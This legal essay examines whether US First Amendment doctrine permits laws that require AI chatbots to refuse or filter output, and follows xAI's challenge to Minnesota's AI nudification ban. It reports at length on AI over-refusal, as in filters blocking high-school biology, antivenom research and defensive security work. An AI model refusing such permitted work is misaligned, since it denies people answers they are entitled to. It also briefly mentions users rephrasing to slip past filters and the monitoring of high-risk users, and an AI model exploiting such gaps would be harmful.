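Minnesota's highest court considered a similar question in 2014, in the case of a former nurse who had urged people he met online to kill themselves. It struck down the state's bans on encouraging and advising suicide but upheld the ban on assisting it, even where the assistance consists of words. A state that adopted this distinction could still stop a chatbot from giving a suicidal user instructions, but might not be able to stop it from expressing approval. A court might well avoid that uncomfortable result by finding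 that a rule limited to users in danger satisfies strict scrutiny.

Chiles was also defending her own right to speak, which a chatbot does not have. The company would probably have to rely on its users' right to receive the advice, and the majority said almost nothing about listeners. Justice Jackson, the only dissenter, did discuss them, arguing that patients benefit only from hearing about treatments within the accepted standard of care because they cannot evaluate competing medical opinions themselves. Her argument depends on the relationship between a patient and a licensed professional, so it does not apply directly to a chatbot. A state could still argue that users are even less able to judge a machine's advice.

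### Is scrutiny weaker when only listeners have rights?

Salib and two other law professors, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein, have a different reason for thinking courts should review most AI safety laws leniently. Their Lawfare article, *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, defended SB 1047, a California bill that the governor later vetoed. The bill would have required developers either to rule out a model's most dangerous capabilities or to take precautions against their use.

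They start from Salib's premise that a model's answers are generally nobody's expression, so the only interests at stake are those of listeners and of people who use the model as a tool. They write that the Supreme Court reviews such cases deferentially, often under intermediate scrutiny. If this is right, California could defend its filter under the lower standard even if the filter is plainly content-based.

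The cases that listeners won give this claim little support. In Lamont, the Court did not name a level of scrutiny, but Justice Brennan wrote in his concurrence that the government must use the least intrusive regulation adequate for its purpose, which sounds much more like strict scrutiny. In Stanley, the Court held that Georgia had no business controlling a man's thoughts, and did not defer to the state's wish to protect his mind from obscene films.

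Courts now apply Central Hudson's intermediate test to restrictions on truthful advertising, like the one the customers defeated in Virginia Pharmacy, whether a listener or the advertiser sues. The lower standard comes from the commercial nature of the speech, so Virginia Pharmacy, the professors' best example, does not show that courts lower the standard because a listener sued.

Bellotti is the clearest evidence against the professors' view. The Court did not settle what rights the banks themselves had, but it still required Massachusetts to show a compelling interest and a closely drawn law, and it ruled against the state.

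The recent TikTok decision also fits poorly with the professors' claim. The users argued that the ban would burden both their own speech and their ability to receive other people's speech. The Court listed the right to receive information alongside the rights of editors and speakers, citing Martin v. City of Struthers. It then chose intermediate scrutiny because the statute and the government's reason for it were content-neutral. Nothing in that part of the opinion suggests the Court would have applied a lower level of scrutiny if only viewers had sued.

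Courts deferred to the government in Mandel and Red Lion, but for reasons specific to immigration and broadcasting.

The professors' claim about tools for expression has the same weakness. In Ward v. Rock Against Racism (1989), the Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld New York City's control of the sound equipment at concerts in Central Park, because the city was concerned about noise. The city could not have relied on intermediate scrutiny if it had turned down only songs that criticised the mayor. In Minneapolis Star, the case about the tax on paper and ink, the Court demanded an interest of compelling importance.

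Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein compare safety rules to a ban on fires in a dry year, which is valid even if it temporarily stops protesters from burning effigies. The comparison works much better for a model that sends commands directly to a machine than for one that writes answers about suicide or weapons. A fire spreads whether or not anyone understands the protest, but a written answer does harm only if someone reads it and is moved or informed by it.

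They also agree that courts should strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government. But like that law, a ban on discussing suicide depends on what the words communicate. The state has a far better motive for the suicide ban, but under Reed a good motive is not enough to avoid strict scrutiny.

The professors' argument is stronger if it is limited to laws with a reason unrelated to any message, since those laws get intermediate scrutiny whoever sues. None of the cases listeners won involved text without a human author, so the Supreme Court could also create a lower standard for AI output without overruling any of them. It seems more likely to do so through Kagan's approach, because that approach depends on the risk of censorship and would let courts stay strict about a ban on criticising the governor.

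### Four mandates compared

The table assumes that a court treats AI output as speech that users have a right to receive. Minnesota's law against making nude images of real people is an example of a ban on a function. xAI calls the law a content-based ban on "the tools of visual expression", CBS News reported. The trial judge let the state enforce the law without deciding the First Amendment question, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026). An appeals court has since put the law on hold, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*. For age limits, the main precedent is Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton (2025), in which the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny to age checks on pornographic websites.

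| Mandate | Likely level of scrutiny | Strongest argument for a different level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A banned topic, such as suicide | Strict | Intermediate, because the rule favours no viewpoint and there is little risk that the state is suppressing ideas |
| A banned function, such as providing therapy or making nude images of real people | Probably strict, because the law defines the function by the content or purpose of the output | Intermediate for therapy, because the state is setting qualifications; for images, because the state is protecting the person shown and not targeting an idea |
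| A compute or capability threshold | Intermediate for compute; uncertain for capability | Strict for capability, because the law depends on what a model can write |
| An age limit | Intermediate, if it covers chatbots whatever they discuss or only sexual material that minors have no right to see | Strict, if it covers only chatbots that discuss certain other subjects or talk in a certain way, such as romantically |

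## Narrow tailoring of refusals and filters

If a court applied strict scrutiny to SB 243, California would have to prove that its rule on self-harm content is narrowly tailored. The case would then depend mostly on evidence of how many people in danger the rule protects and how many novelists are blocked by filters when they ask for something like a character's diary.

### What the state has to prove

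Few opinions list every element of tailoring, but between them they require a state to prove five things:

1. The harm is real. In Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association (2011), California defended a ban on selling violent video games to minors with studies linking the games to aggression. The Supreme Court struck down the ban, partly because the studies found a correlation and did not show that the games caused anything.
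2. The rule reduces the harm to a meaningful degree.
3. The rule costs little lawful speech. Lawyers call a rule that costs too much "overinclusive".
4. The rule has no serious gaps. California had left violent cartoons alone, so the Court doubted that the state was really pursuing the interest it claimed.
5. No less restrictive alternative would work as well.

California could point to deaths like Sewell Setzer's, but under Brown it would need evidence that chatbots contribute to suicides. TechFreedom's Barthold (2026) notes in *AI + 1A* that so many people use chatbots that some will kill themselves soon after using one, whatever it told them. Transcripts should help the state, since they record what the chatbot wrote to someone who was already talking about death. The video game researchers had no comparable record. The challenger would also argue that the law covers too little, because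 novels and films about suicide remain available to everyone. California could answer that chatbots, unlike novels and films, respond to a particular user's despair.

The size of the benefit matters too. In Brown, the games industry already had a voluntary rating system that most shops followed, and the Court wrote that government has no compelling interest in "each marginal percentage point by which its goals are advanced". A state that orders companies to run filters they already use may face the same objection.

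Laws sometimes pass the narrow tailoring test. Minnesota's highest court upheld a ban on sharing private sexual images because the law defined the images tightly, required intent and lack of consent, and exempted uses such as science and journalism. Masnick and Gellis recount the ruling in *strict scrutiny*, a collection of posts on the website Techdirt.

Intermediate scrutiny relaxes some of these requirements. The harm must still be real, but judges give more weight to a legislature's predictions, as they did for the cable rules in Turner. Gaps in a law's coverage matter less. The biggest change is that the government no longer has to choose the least restrictive alternative, which is why TikTok's proposals failed. But it still cannot burden substantially more speech than necessary. In McCullen v. Coakley (2014), the Court applied intermediate scrutiny to a Massachusetts law that kept most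 people 35 feet from the entrances of abortion clinics, and unanimously struck it down. The state had not seriously tried narrower measures, such as prosecuting people who blocked the doors.

### Earlier filters in court

The internet cases began with Reno v. ACLU (1997). Congress had made it a crime to send minors indecent material online. The Court struck down the law because it would have suppressed a large amount of speech that adults had a right to receive, since many websites had no affordable way to tell who was a minor.

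United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group (2000) concerned a law on sexually explicit cable channels. Cable companies scrambled these channels for households that had not subscribed, but the pictures sometimes came through, so Congress told the companies to scramble them completely or show them only late at night. Most companies chose the late hours, and adults lost the channels for two-thirds of the day. Another provision already let any household have a channel blocked free of charge. Fewer than 0.5% of subscribers had asked for this, and the government took that as proof that the alternative did not work. The Court thought the low number might equally mean that parents had never heard of the option or did not mind, and it ruled for Playboy because the government had not shown that a well-publicised version would fail.

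Congress also tried again online with the Child Online Protection Act. Under it, commercial websites faced a $50,000 fine and six months in prison for posting material harmful to minors, with a defence for sites that checked visitors' ages. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004), five justices kept the law on hold because parents could install filtering software instead, which the justices thought might even work better. One witness had estimated that 40% of the harmful material came from overseas, where the statute would have little effect. A commission that Congress had set up rated filters on servers 7.4 for effectiveness and adult-identity checks 5.9.

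The trial court had not been given figures on how often filters made mistakes. This counted against the government, which has to prove that an alternative is less effective, not just that it has flaws. Justice Breyer objected in dissent that filters already existed and had not solved the problem, and that doing nothing is always less restrictive than doing something. The majority replied that filters were more than the status quo because Congress could do a good deal to promote them. The law never took effect.

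Ashcroft, which a state might cite as approval of filters, involved software that ran on a family's own computer and that any adult could turn off. The Court preferred that software because it restricted speech "at the receiving end". SB 243's filter runs at the source, and the novelist cannot turn it off. Under Ashcroft, California would have to explain why a filter that adults control would not be enough. It has a better explanation than Congress had for pornography, because a suicidal adult could turn the filter off just when it was needed.

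An adult's ability to remove a filter also helped decide United States v. American Library Association (2003), which concerned the federal law that made filters a condition of library funding. The trial court's *Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA) Ruling* described the trade-off between overblocking and underblocking as inherent in the technology, but the Supreme Court upheld the condition without a majority opinion. Four justices relied partly on how easily a patron could ask a librarian to unblock a page or switch off the filter. Justice Kennedy, who agreed only with the result, said that a new challenge would be possible if a library could not do either for an adult.

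The four justices added that nobody has a right to get information from a public library without any risk of embarrassment. That makes some sense when the government is deciding what to supply. But when the government comes between private parties, as in Lamont, making people ask for the speech is itself the constitutional problem.

The largest count of wrongly blocked speech comes from a Pennsylvania case. The state's attorney general told internet providers to disable access to particular child pornography sites, which nobody had a right to see. But many websites share a numerical address, so providers that blocked an address also blocked the other sites at that address, as EFF's *Law "Blacked Out" More than a Million Legitimate Websites* explains. eWeek's *Innocent Web Sites Shut Down* gives the example of a rural community centre whose webmaster learned that its site was down only when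 a county supervisor complained about not finding information there.

In *Center for Democracy & Technology v. Pappert* (2004), a federal judge in Philadelphia found that providers had blocked more than 1.1 million innocent sites while trying to block fewer than 400 illegal ones. ACLU's *Federal Court Strikes Down Pennsylvania Law* reported that the illegal material stayed available. The Pennsylvania law failed even under intermediate scrutiny.

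Pappert is the best precedent for a user who objects to a filter's mistakes. It shows that a state can lose because its law blocks lawful speech, even when the speech it targets is unprotected. It also weakens the argument that a company, not the state, chose a clumsy method. Pennsylvania also let providers choose the method, but with the technology of the time, they could not have complied without blocking a great deal of innocent speech.

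### Over-refusal in current models

The kind of evidence missing in Ashcroft now exists for AI. Researchers have measured over-refusal, an AI system's refusal of a harmless or lawful request. The companies they studied chose their own filters, but the figures suggest how many such requests a legal duty would block. A duty backed by damages would probably push companies to block more.

The error rate is low on ordinary conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested Anthropic's filters on 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations and found that they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. The production system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) refused 0.05% of traffic.

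When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a weaker model, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an anonymous test from around the launch, put 120 multiple-choice exam questions to the model. The filter blocked 43, including 11 of 15 in virology and all 15 in high-school biology, one of which was about natural selection in giraffes. It blocked none of the 45 in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. Fifteen questions per subject is a small sample, but a filter that blocked only half of high-school biology questions would almost never block all fifteen.

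Anthropic expected the problem to shrink. An executive said in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch. An update in August cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, though Anthropic still sends questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model. If a statute had required the June filter, high-school students might still be unable to get the answer about giraffes. The Court had a similar concern in Ashcroft, where the trial court's findings about the internet were five years old.

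*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models on 144 benign biology prompts and 398 risky ones, running each prompt ten times. Most models answered more than 98% of the benign prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% of them, but it refused 96.4% of the risky prompts, more than any other model. Its mistaken refusals were concentrated in topics the researchers had deliberately placed near the boundary between benign and risky, so a typical biology student would probably see fewer refusals than these figures suggest.

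A model can refuse more risky prompts without refusing many more benign ones. Between May and July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the risky prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its answers to the benign ones hardly changed. A challenger could use that result to argue that a better filter is a less restrictive alternative.

Refusal rates are much higher for research tasks. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of model and agent software on 61 tasks adapted from published biology and 46 fictional tasks with a concealed hazard. The combinations refused between 7% and 74% of the published tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones, and nearly all refused a larger share of the published tasks. One legitimate task, similar to antivenom research, asked for molecules that bind to a cobra toxin. The hazardous tasks included a request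 for help producing a protein that only an attached file identified as toxic. Most refusals came from filters that ran before the model had reasoned about the task, and these filters seemed to respond to vocabulary.

The experts who wrote the legitimate tasks often used risky-sounding words, so these rates do not represent biology in general. They are still a problem for a state, because a filter that blocks antivenom work more readily than a disguised toxin suppresses legitimate speech and does a poor job of preventing harm.

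Filters built for one subject can block fewer legitimate requests than general-purpose ones. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) reports that a filter built for biology blocked 1.0% of 300 benign prompts about proteins, while a general-purpose filter blocked 11.3%. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports no refusals among 288 legitimate research plans. That result is still statistically compatible with a true error rate of about 1%, which would produce a noticeable number of wrongful refusals on a service with millions of users.

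In cybersecurity, defenders have to use attackers' vocabulary. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) collected 2,390 prompts from students who were defending live computer systems in a national competition. Three models refused 12.2% of all the prompts and 43.8% of those about system hardening (closing weaknesses before an attacker finds them). They refused 21.8% of the prompts that mentioned having permission and 11.6% of the rest, perhaps because people trying to trick a model often claim permission too. The models date from 2024, and the refusal figures include vague answers.

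Newer models also block some harmless requests. SC Media reported that security researchers complained of Fable 5 blocking harmless work. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of requests that it would prefer to allow but blocks to be surer of catching harmful ones. It widened this margin in cybersecurity for Fable 5.1, but reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch.

Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, blame broad topic bans for much over-refusal. They would weigh what a request adds to an attack against its value to defenders and how often legitimate users need it. A statute could hardly specify that balance for every request, but it could avoid requiring companies to ban whole topics.

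### Why rare misuse makes filters costly

Even an accurate filter blocks mostly lawful requests when misuse is rare. Suppose an AI system receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are malicious, and a filter catches 95% of the malicious requests but wrongly blocks 0.5% of the lawful ones. Each day it would block 95 malicious requests and about 50,000 lawful ones. The request counts and filter rates are assumptions, though 0.5% is not far from the 0.38% reported in *Constitutional Classifiers*.

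Write N for all questions, M for the malicious ones, c for the share of malicious questions the filter catches, and f for the share of lawful questions it wrongly blocks. Then:

Lawful requests blocked per malicious request stopped = f × (N − M) ÷ (c × M)

With the numbers above, the answer is about 526. It depends heavily on f:

| Share of lawful questions wrongly blocked | Lawful questions blocked each day | Lawful questions blocked per malicious one stopped |
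| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 500,000 | 5,263 |
| 0.5% | 50,000 | 526 |
| 0.05% | 5,000 | 53 |
| 0.005% | 500 | 5 |

To block no more lawful questions than malicious ones, the filter could make only about one mistake in every 105,000 lawful questions.

Catching the last few malicious requests can block an especially large number of lawful answers. If a stricter setting raised the number caught from 95 to 99 but doubled the error rate from 0.5% to 1%, the system would block another 50,000 lawful answers, or 12,500 for each additional malicious request stopped. A challenger would quote the Court's statement in *Brown* that the government does not have a compelling interest in "each marginal percentage point by which its goals are advanced."

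An appeals process would only partly solve the problem of blocked lawful answers. If a fifth of users appealed when the filter blocked their lawful questions, and reviewers restored nine in ten of their answers, users would get back 9,000 answers and still lose 41,000. At five minutes an appeal, the company would need more than a hundred full-time reviewers. If everyone behind the 95 malicious requests also appealed, and reviewers wrongly approved 5% of those appeals, about five would succeed. Many lawful users would never appeal because they needed the answer at once or did not want to explain to a stranger why they had asked about suicide.

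California's filter might do much better by this calculation, because people in distress are far more common than people planning a biological attack. If 15,000 of the 10 million questions came from users at risk of suicide, the original filter would catch 14,250 of those questions and wrongly block about 49,900 others, which is about 3.5 wrongful blocks for each correct one, down from 526.

A filter with a low average error rate can also make most of its errors on one group of users. Suppose 200,000 of the daily questions are about biology and all 50,000 mistakes fall on them. A filter with a 0.5% overall error rate would then block about a quarter of lawful biology questions. A judge would probably care about that more than about the overall rate.

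The ratio alone can't settle whether a filter is worthwhile, because refusing a lawful request and answering a malicious one do different amounts of harm. Let H be the harm from one successful misuse, p the chance that answering a malicious request causes it, and L the harm from losing one lawful answer. In the original example, the filter does more good than harm if p × H is greater than 526 × L. For a filter against spam, H is small, so losing 526 lawful answers would do more harm than the filter prevents. But if one in every million answered malicious requests led to an attack that killed a million people, each answer would cause one death on average, and most people would give up 526 answers to homework questions to prevent a death. Anthropic defended its broad biology filter on similar grounds, arguing that misuse could be catastrophic.

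The weak point in such a calculation is usually p, which should count only harm that would not have happened anyway. A malicious user may have other options. Marshall and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.1, the least cautious model they tested, answered 379 of the 398 risky prompts, although they did not measure whether the answers were good enough to cause harm. A user can also rephrase and try again. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of getting past the filter, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is about 23%.

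Courts do not normally make this calculation. Under strict scrutiny, the severity of a harm helps a state show a compelling interest and probably affects how many mistakes a judge will tolerate. But the state must still consider alternatives. In both Playboy and Ashcroft, the government lost despite having a compelling interest.

### Alternatives to a mandatory filter

A state could punish people who misuse AI without restricting the answers other people get. In Bartnicki v. Vopper (2001), the Supreme Court said that the normal way to deter unlawful conduct is to punish the person who engages in it, and McCullen shows that a state has to consider this option seriously even under intermediate scrutiny. But the threat of prison works poorly on attackers who are abroad, anonymous or willing to die.

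Monitoring lets a company respond to a person's behaviour over time, not just to one suspicious sentence. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can make it refuse more requests from users flagged as potentially high risk, while other users keep the normal boundary. OpenAI also describes monitoring that can stop potentially unauthorised activity. Some requests remain hard to judge because they look a lot like ordinary science. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) describes one such request, for help with a grant application about making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Monitoring also burdens listeners, because people ask fewer questions when they know that someone may read them. If the law made companies pass the questions to officials, users could cite Lamont.

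Challengers will often propose voluntary safeguards, as they did in Ashcroft, and a state can now respond with examples of such safeguards failing. In *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Constantin (2026) reported that the company's biology filters had not covered those chats. This is good evidence that promises alone are unreliable, but it supports a law requiring companies to keep the safeguards they have announced more strongly than a law dictating which subjects to refuse.

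Another approach is to give vetted users fewer refusals. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a programme that reduces safeguards for approved organisations working on systems they are authorised to protect. This addresses the problem the student defenders faced, because a company can check claims of permission that a model can't. But a self-taught researcher with no employer may have trouble qualifying.

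Legislatures could also make companies pay for harm they cause. Liability bans nothing, but whether it is less restrictive than a filter depends on the standard. In Smith v. California (1959), the Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that made booksellers criminally liable for obscene books even if they did not know what was in them. It reasoned that booksellers would stock only books they had inspected, so the public would lose lawful books as well. Barthold applies the same reasoning to AI companies facing vague duties. SB 243's damages of at least $1,000 per violation could likewise lead companies to block lawful output. Companies would feel less pressure to refuse every related request if they were liable only when they knew of a specific danger and ignored it.

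How well each alternative works depends on the harm:

| Alternative | Self-harm | Cybercrime | Biological weapons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Punishing misuse | Useless, because the user is the person at risk | Useful if police can find and reach the attacker | Too late once an attack succeeds |
| Monitoring | Can pick up a crisis across several conversations, but may stop people confiding | Good at spotting repeated attempts | Useful, though disguised research may pass |
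| Verified access | A poor fit, since novelists have no credentials to show | Suits security firms better than hobbyists | Suits established laboratories |
| Liability | Encourages careful design or blanket refusal, depending on the standard | Weak where many other causes contributed | Weak, because damages could exceed what any company can pay |

For self-harm, the most serious narrower alternative is for the chatbot to write the novelist's diary, show the crisis line number beside it, and refuse only when a user's own messages suggest danger. California would have to prove that this protects fewer people than blocking the diary. Its best argument is that someone in danger can also claim to be writing a novel.

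## The court fight over Minnesota's ban on AI-made nude images

The novelist's dispute with California is invented, but xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, has gone to court over a real law that requires AI systems to refuse requests, Minnesota's ban on AI-made nude images of real people. xAI lost three times before a federal trial judge, but in October 2026 it persuaded an appeals court to pause enforcement of the ban. No court has yet decided whether the ban violates the First Amendment.

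### What the law bans

The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, or HF 1606, prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other service from letting a user "nudify" an image with it, or from doing so on the user's behalf. Nudifying means altering or generating an image "to depict an intimate part not depicted in an original unaltered image" of an identifiable person. The term covers only images "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe" the intimate part is that person's own.

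Reason's *Minnesota’s nudification ban could punish people over parodies and stripped-down selfies* (2026) quotes the state's broad definition of "intimate part", which includes the inner thigh and the breast "of a human being", so a man's bare chest may count. The only exemption is for services that require the user's own technical skill, so someone can lawfully make a picture by hand in Photoshop that Grok is not allowed to make from a one-line request.

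The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The person in the picture can also sue for up to three times their actual losses, plus punitive damages and legal fees. TechSpot reported xAI's calculation that a company whose users made 100,000 such images would owe $50 billion. That figure assumes the maximum penalty for each image, and a court could impose far less.

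### The evidence before the legislature

Three women told a House committee in February 2026 that a man they trusted had made pornographic images of them from ordinary photographs. He had taken Jessica Guistolise's picture from her private Facebook account, and she testified that he had done the same to more than 80 other women. Megan Hurley missed two months of work and went into debt while recovering and helping to identify the others.

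Much of this record appears in the state's main brief, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). RAINN, which runs the National Sexual Assault Hotline, told legislators that over 24 million people had used nudifying apps in one month. Legislators also received an estimate that one image-editing tool had produced about 3 million realistic sexualised images in its first 11 days, including 23,000 of children. The attorney general's office identifies the tool as Grok in *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026).

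This is much better evidence than California had for its ban on violent video games, because the images themselves are the injury and the victims can describe it. But it mostly concerns images of people who had not consented, and the statute also covers other images. The House passed the bill 132 to 1 and the Senate 65 to 0, according to the Minnesota House's *Rep. Jess Hanson blasts Elon Musk’s challenge of Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026).

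### xAI's objections

xAI accepts that Minnesota has a legitimate interest in stopping people from sharing fake nudes of others without their consent. Its complaint is that HF 1606 goes much further:

- The ban applies even if the person in the picture agreed to it, or is the user who asked for it.
- A company is liable once its service makes the image, even if the user never shows it to anyone.
- The state does not have to prove that the company intended or even knew about the image. There is no safe harbour, meaning a rule that protects companies that took reasonable precautions.
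- The law has no exemption for art, medicine, science, journalism or political satire.

One of xAI's examples is an AI-made picture that President Trump posted of himself and other officials bare-chested in the Lincoln Memorial reflecting pool. In its lawsuit, quoted by News From The States, xAI argues that the picture shows an "intimate part" of at least the president, the vice president and the interior secretary.

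Some people who dislike nudifying apps share these concerns. According to Techdirt's *Judge To xAI*, the ACLU of Minnesota supported an early version of the bill but opposed the final one. The law professor Jeff Kosseff, interviewed in MPR News' *First Amendment questions at center of lawsuit against Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026), thinks xAI has strong arguments, above all because the ban applies regardless of consent. But he thinks Minnesota's law is easier to defend than a California law on election deepfakes, which a court largely blocked, because the California law restricted political speech.

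Texas has a narrower law. According to Fortune (2026), it makes a website or app owner liable if the owner knew the person depicted had not consented, or if the owner failed to take the image down promptly after being told about it.

### State v. Casillas

Minnesota had already defended a law on sexual images successfully. Michael Casillas had used a former girlfriend's passwords to get sexual images of her, and shared them over her objections. His case, State v. Casillas (2020), is the one in which the Minnesota Supreme Court held that the state's ban on sharing private sexual images survived strict scrutiny. HF 1606 lacks most of the limits that saved the earlier law:

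| | The law upheld in Casillas | HF 1606 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who is liable | The person who shares the image | The company whose service makes it |
| What triggers liability | Intentional sharing | Making the image, even if only the user sees it |
| Consent of the person shown | A defence | Irrelevant |
| Exempt uses | Several, including science and journalism | None, except on services that require the user's own technical skill |
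| Penalty | Criminal | Civil |

The state misreads Casillas when it cites the decision in its brief for the claim that non-consensual sexual images are "constitutionally unprotected". Techdirt's *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026) quotes the passage in which the court declined to create a new category of unprotected speech because the state had "failed to carry the heavy burden" of justifying one, which left the images protected.

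Casillas does not bind the federal judges in xAI's case, because a state court has no final say on the federal Constitution. They could also decide that a civil penalty on a company calls for less care than a prison sentence for an individual. But Casillas is still an awkward precedent for Minnesota, because the state's highest court had already shown legislators how to write a law that would survive a constitutional challenge.

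### Whose speech is it?

The state first argues that the case does not involve xAI's speech. It says that Grok Imagine, the image generator, is a tool, and points out that xAI's own complaint describes the output as images "that users create". The state wrote in an earlier brief, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion* (2026), that the only First Amendment interests arguably at stake were those of xAI's users.

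The state then argues that xAI cannot assert the rights of users whose conduct it is trying to stop. xAI's terms forbid nudifying real people, and the company bans users who do it and has sued some of them.

This argument is convincing for a user who wants to make a nude image of a classmate. Even if he sued in his own name, he would have no willing supplier, because xAI says it would refuse him with or without the statute. The argument is much weaker for a user who wants to see herself in a swimsuit or put a bare-chested senator in a cartoonish boxing ring. xAI wants to serve those users, but the threat of a fine stands in the way. Their interests align with the company's in the way that third-party standing normally requires.

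Judge Conway let Character Technologies assert its users' rights in Garcia. Minnesota cites her decision for treating a chatbot as a product but does not mention her ruling on users' rights. Even if xAI lost on standing, its users could still sue under the state's argument. They would also have a better claim than most chatbot users to be speakers themselves, since someone who asks for a satirical picture and posts it is expressing an opinion. Kosseff expects courts eventually to weigh the interests of the company, the person who writes the prompt and the person who receives the image.

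### A ban on a feature

Minnesota also argues that HF 1606 regulates conduct, by limiting what features a tool may have, and so should get at most intermediate scrutiny. It relies heavily on Green v. Department of Justice (2024), in which a federal appeals court upheld a ban on tools for breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works. The court compared selling such tools to selling lock picks for breaking into bookstores.

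The analogy is weak. A program that breaks the lock on a DVD is illegal whichever film is on the disc, but Grok's editing feature becomes illegal only when the picture shows an inner thigh, a breast or another listed part, so applying the law requires looking at what the picture depicts. The state argues more persuasively that its aim is to protect the person in the picture, whatever idea the picture conveys. Under Reed, that aim may not be enough to avoid strict scrutiny.

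The state says it would win even under strict scrutiny. Its best argument is that laws against sharing take effect only after someone has found the image, and more than half of victims do not know who made it. The state compares relying on such laws to setting out buckets instead of stopping a leak. It also cites xAI's own figures as evidence that those laws are not enough. While they were in force, xAI suspended 50,000 accounts and, in 2026 alone, filed over 70,000 reports with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

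Those figures are a good reason to regulate the tool as well as the people who misuse it. They do not explain why the law ignores consent, and here the state's answers vary in quality:

- On swimwear, the state says that a competitive swimmer photographed in a Speedo has chosen to appear that way, while someone whose clothed photograph Grok alters has not. This is a fair distinction, but only if the person did not ask for the alteration.
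- On consent, it says that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one. That does not help a patient who wants to see how she might look after breast reconstruction, because the body she wants to see does not exist yet. A better answer would be that no service can reliably tell whether the person in a photograph has agreed.
- On satire, it says the law exempts parody because it covers only realistic images. But the statutory test is whether viewers would believe that the body part is real, not whether they would believe the scene. Everyone may know that the president never swam in the reflecting pool and still take the chest for his.
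- On art and science, it says people can use Photoshop. This supports the claim that the state is regulating a method and not a message. It also means that a skilled forger can inflict the same injury lawfully under HF 1606, although other laws might reach him.

The state may not need to win all of these points. xAI has brought a facial challenge and, after Moody, needs evidence about the law's whole range of applications, but it has given the court large numbers for illegal images and almost none for lawful ones. A judge could keep the law in force against non-consensual pornography and leave the patient or the satirist to bring a narrower case. The state has also asked the federal court to let the Minnesota Supreme Court interpret "intimate part" first if its meaning is unclear, which might remove images of bare-chested men from the dispute.

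### Three months' delay

The trial judge, Donovan Frank, did not decide any of this. A party that wants a law blocked during its lawsuit normally has to show that it is likely to win, that it will otherwise suffer irreparable harm, that blocking the law is fair to the other side, and that blocking it is good for the public. Frank based his decision on the last three.

The governor signed HF 1606 on May 7, but xAI did not sue until July 27 and asked for an emergency order two days later. In *Order*, Frank (2026) denied the request on July 31, the day before the law took effect, because such a delay "suggests that harm is not immediate". On September 4 he denied a preliminary injunction for similar reasons, adding that the balance of harms tipped "steeply in favor of the State". He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. A few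 days later he also refused to suspend the law during xAI's appeal, as Miller (2026) reported in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*.

Frank had a recent precedent for this. In Kohls v. Ellison (2026), the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, declined to block the state's 2023 ban on deepfakes meant to influence elections. Mary Franson, a state legislator who shares satirical videos of politicians, had waited 16 months to ask for an injunction. The court held that the delay undercut the "sense of urgency" such a request needs (Bloomberg Law, *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit*, 2026). The judges added that the case could probably have moved towards a final ruling in the year the plaintiffs spent appealing (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026).

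xAI's delay was much shorter. Its harder problem is that the state describes its losses as purely financial, and courts usually treat money as repairable. But federal courts generally cannot make a state pay damages, so xAI might never recover what an unconstitutional law had cost it. Users are in a different position again. A Minnesotan who lost an editing feature in August would have lost the chance to make a picture, not money, and the company's slowness was not her fault. If the First Amendment interest really belongs to users, as Minnesota says, they are also the people with the best claim to irreparable harm.

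### The October order and Grok

On October 2 the Eighth Circuit granted the injunction that Frank had refused, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to a CBS Minnesota report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). The appeal itself was still undecided.

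The judges evidently did not think that three months' delay ruled out relief. They probably also saw some merit in xAI's constitutional claim, since the chance of winning is normally part of the test. Little else can be inferred from the order. The judges may have thought that xAI has speech rights of its own, that it can assert its users' rights, or that the penalties were too large to risk during the appeal. Other courts cannot cite the order as authority that AI-made images are speech, and the judges who decide the appeal can still rule for Minnesota.

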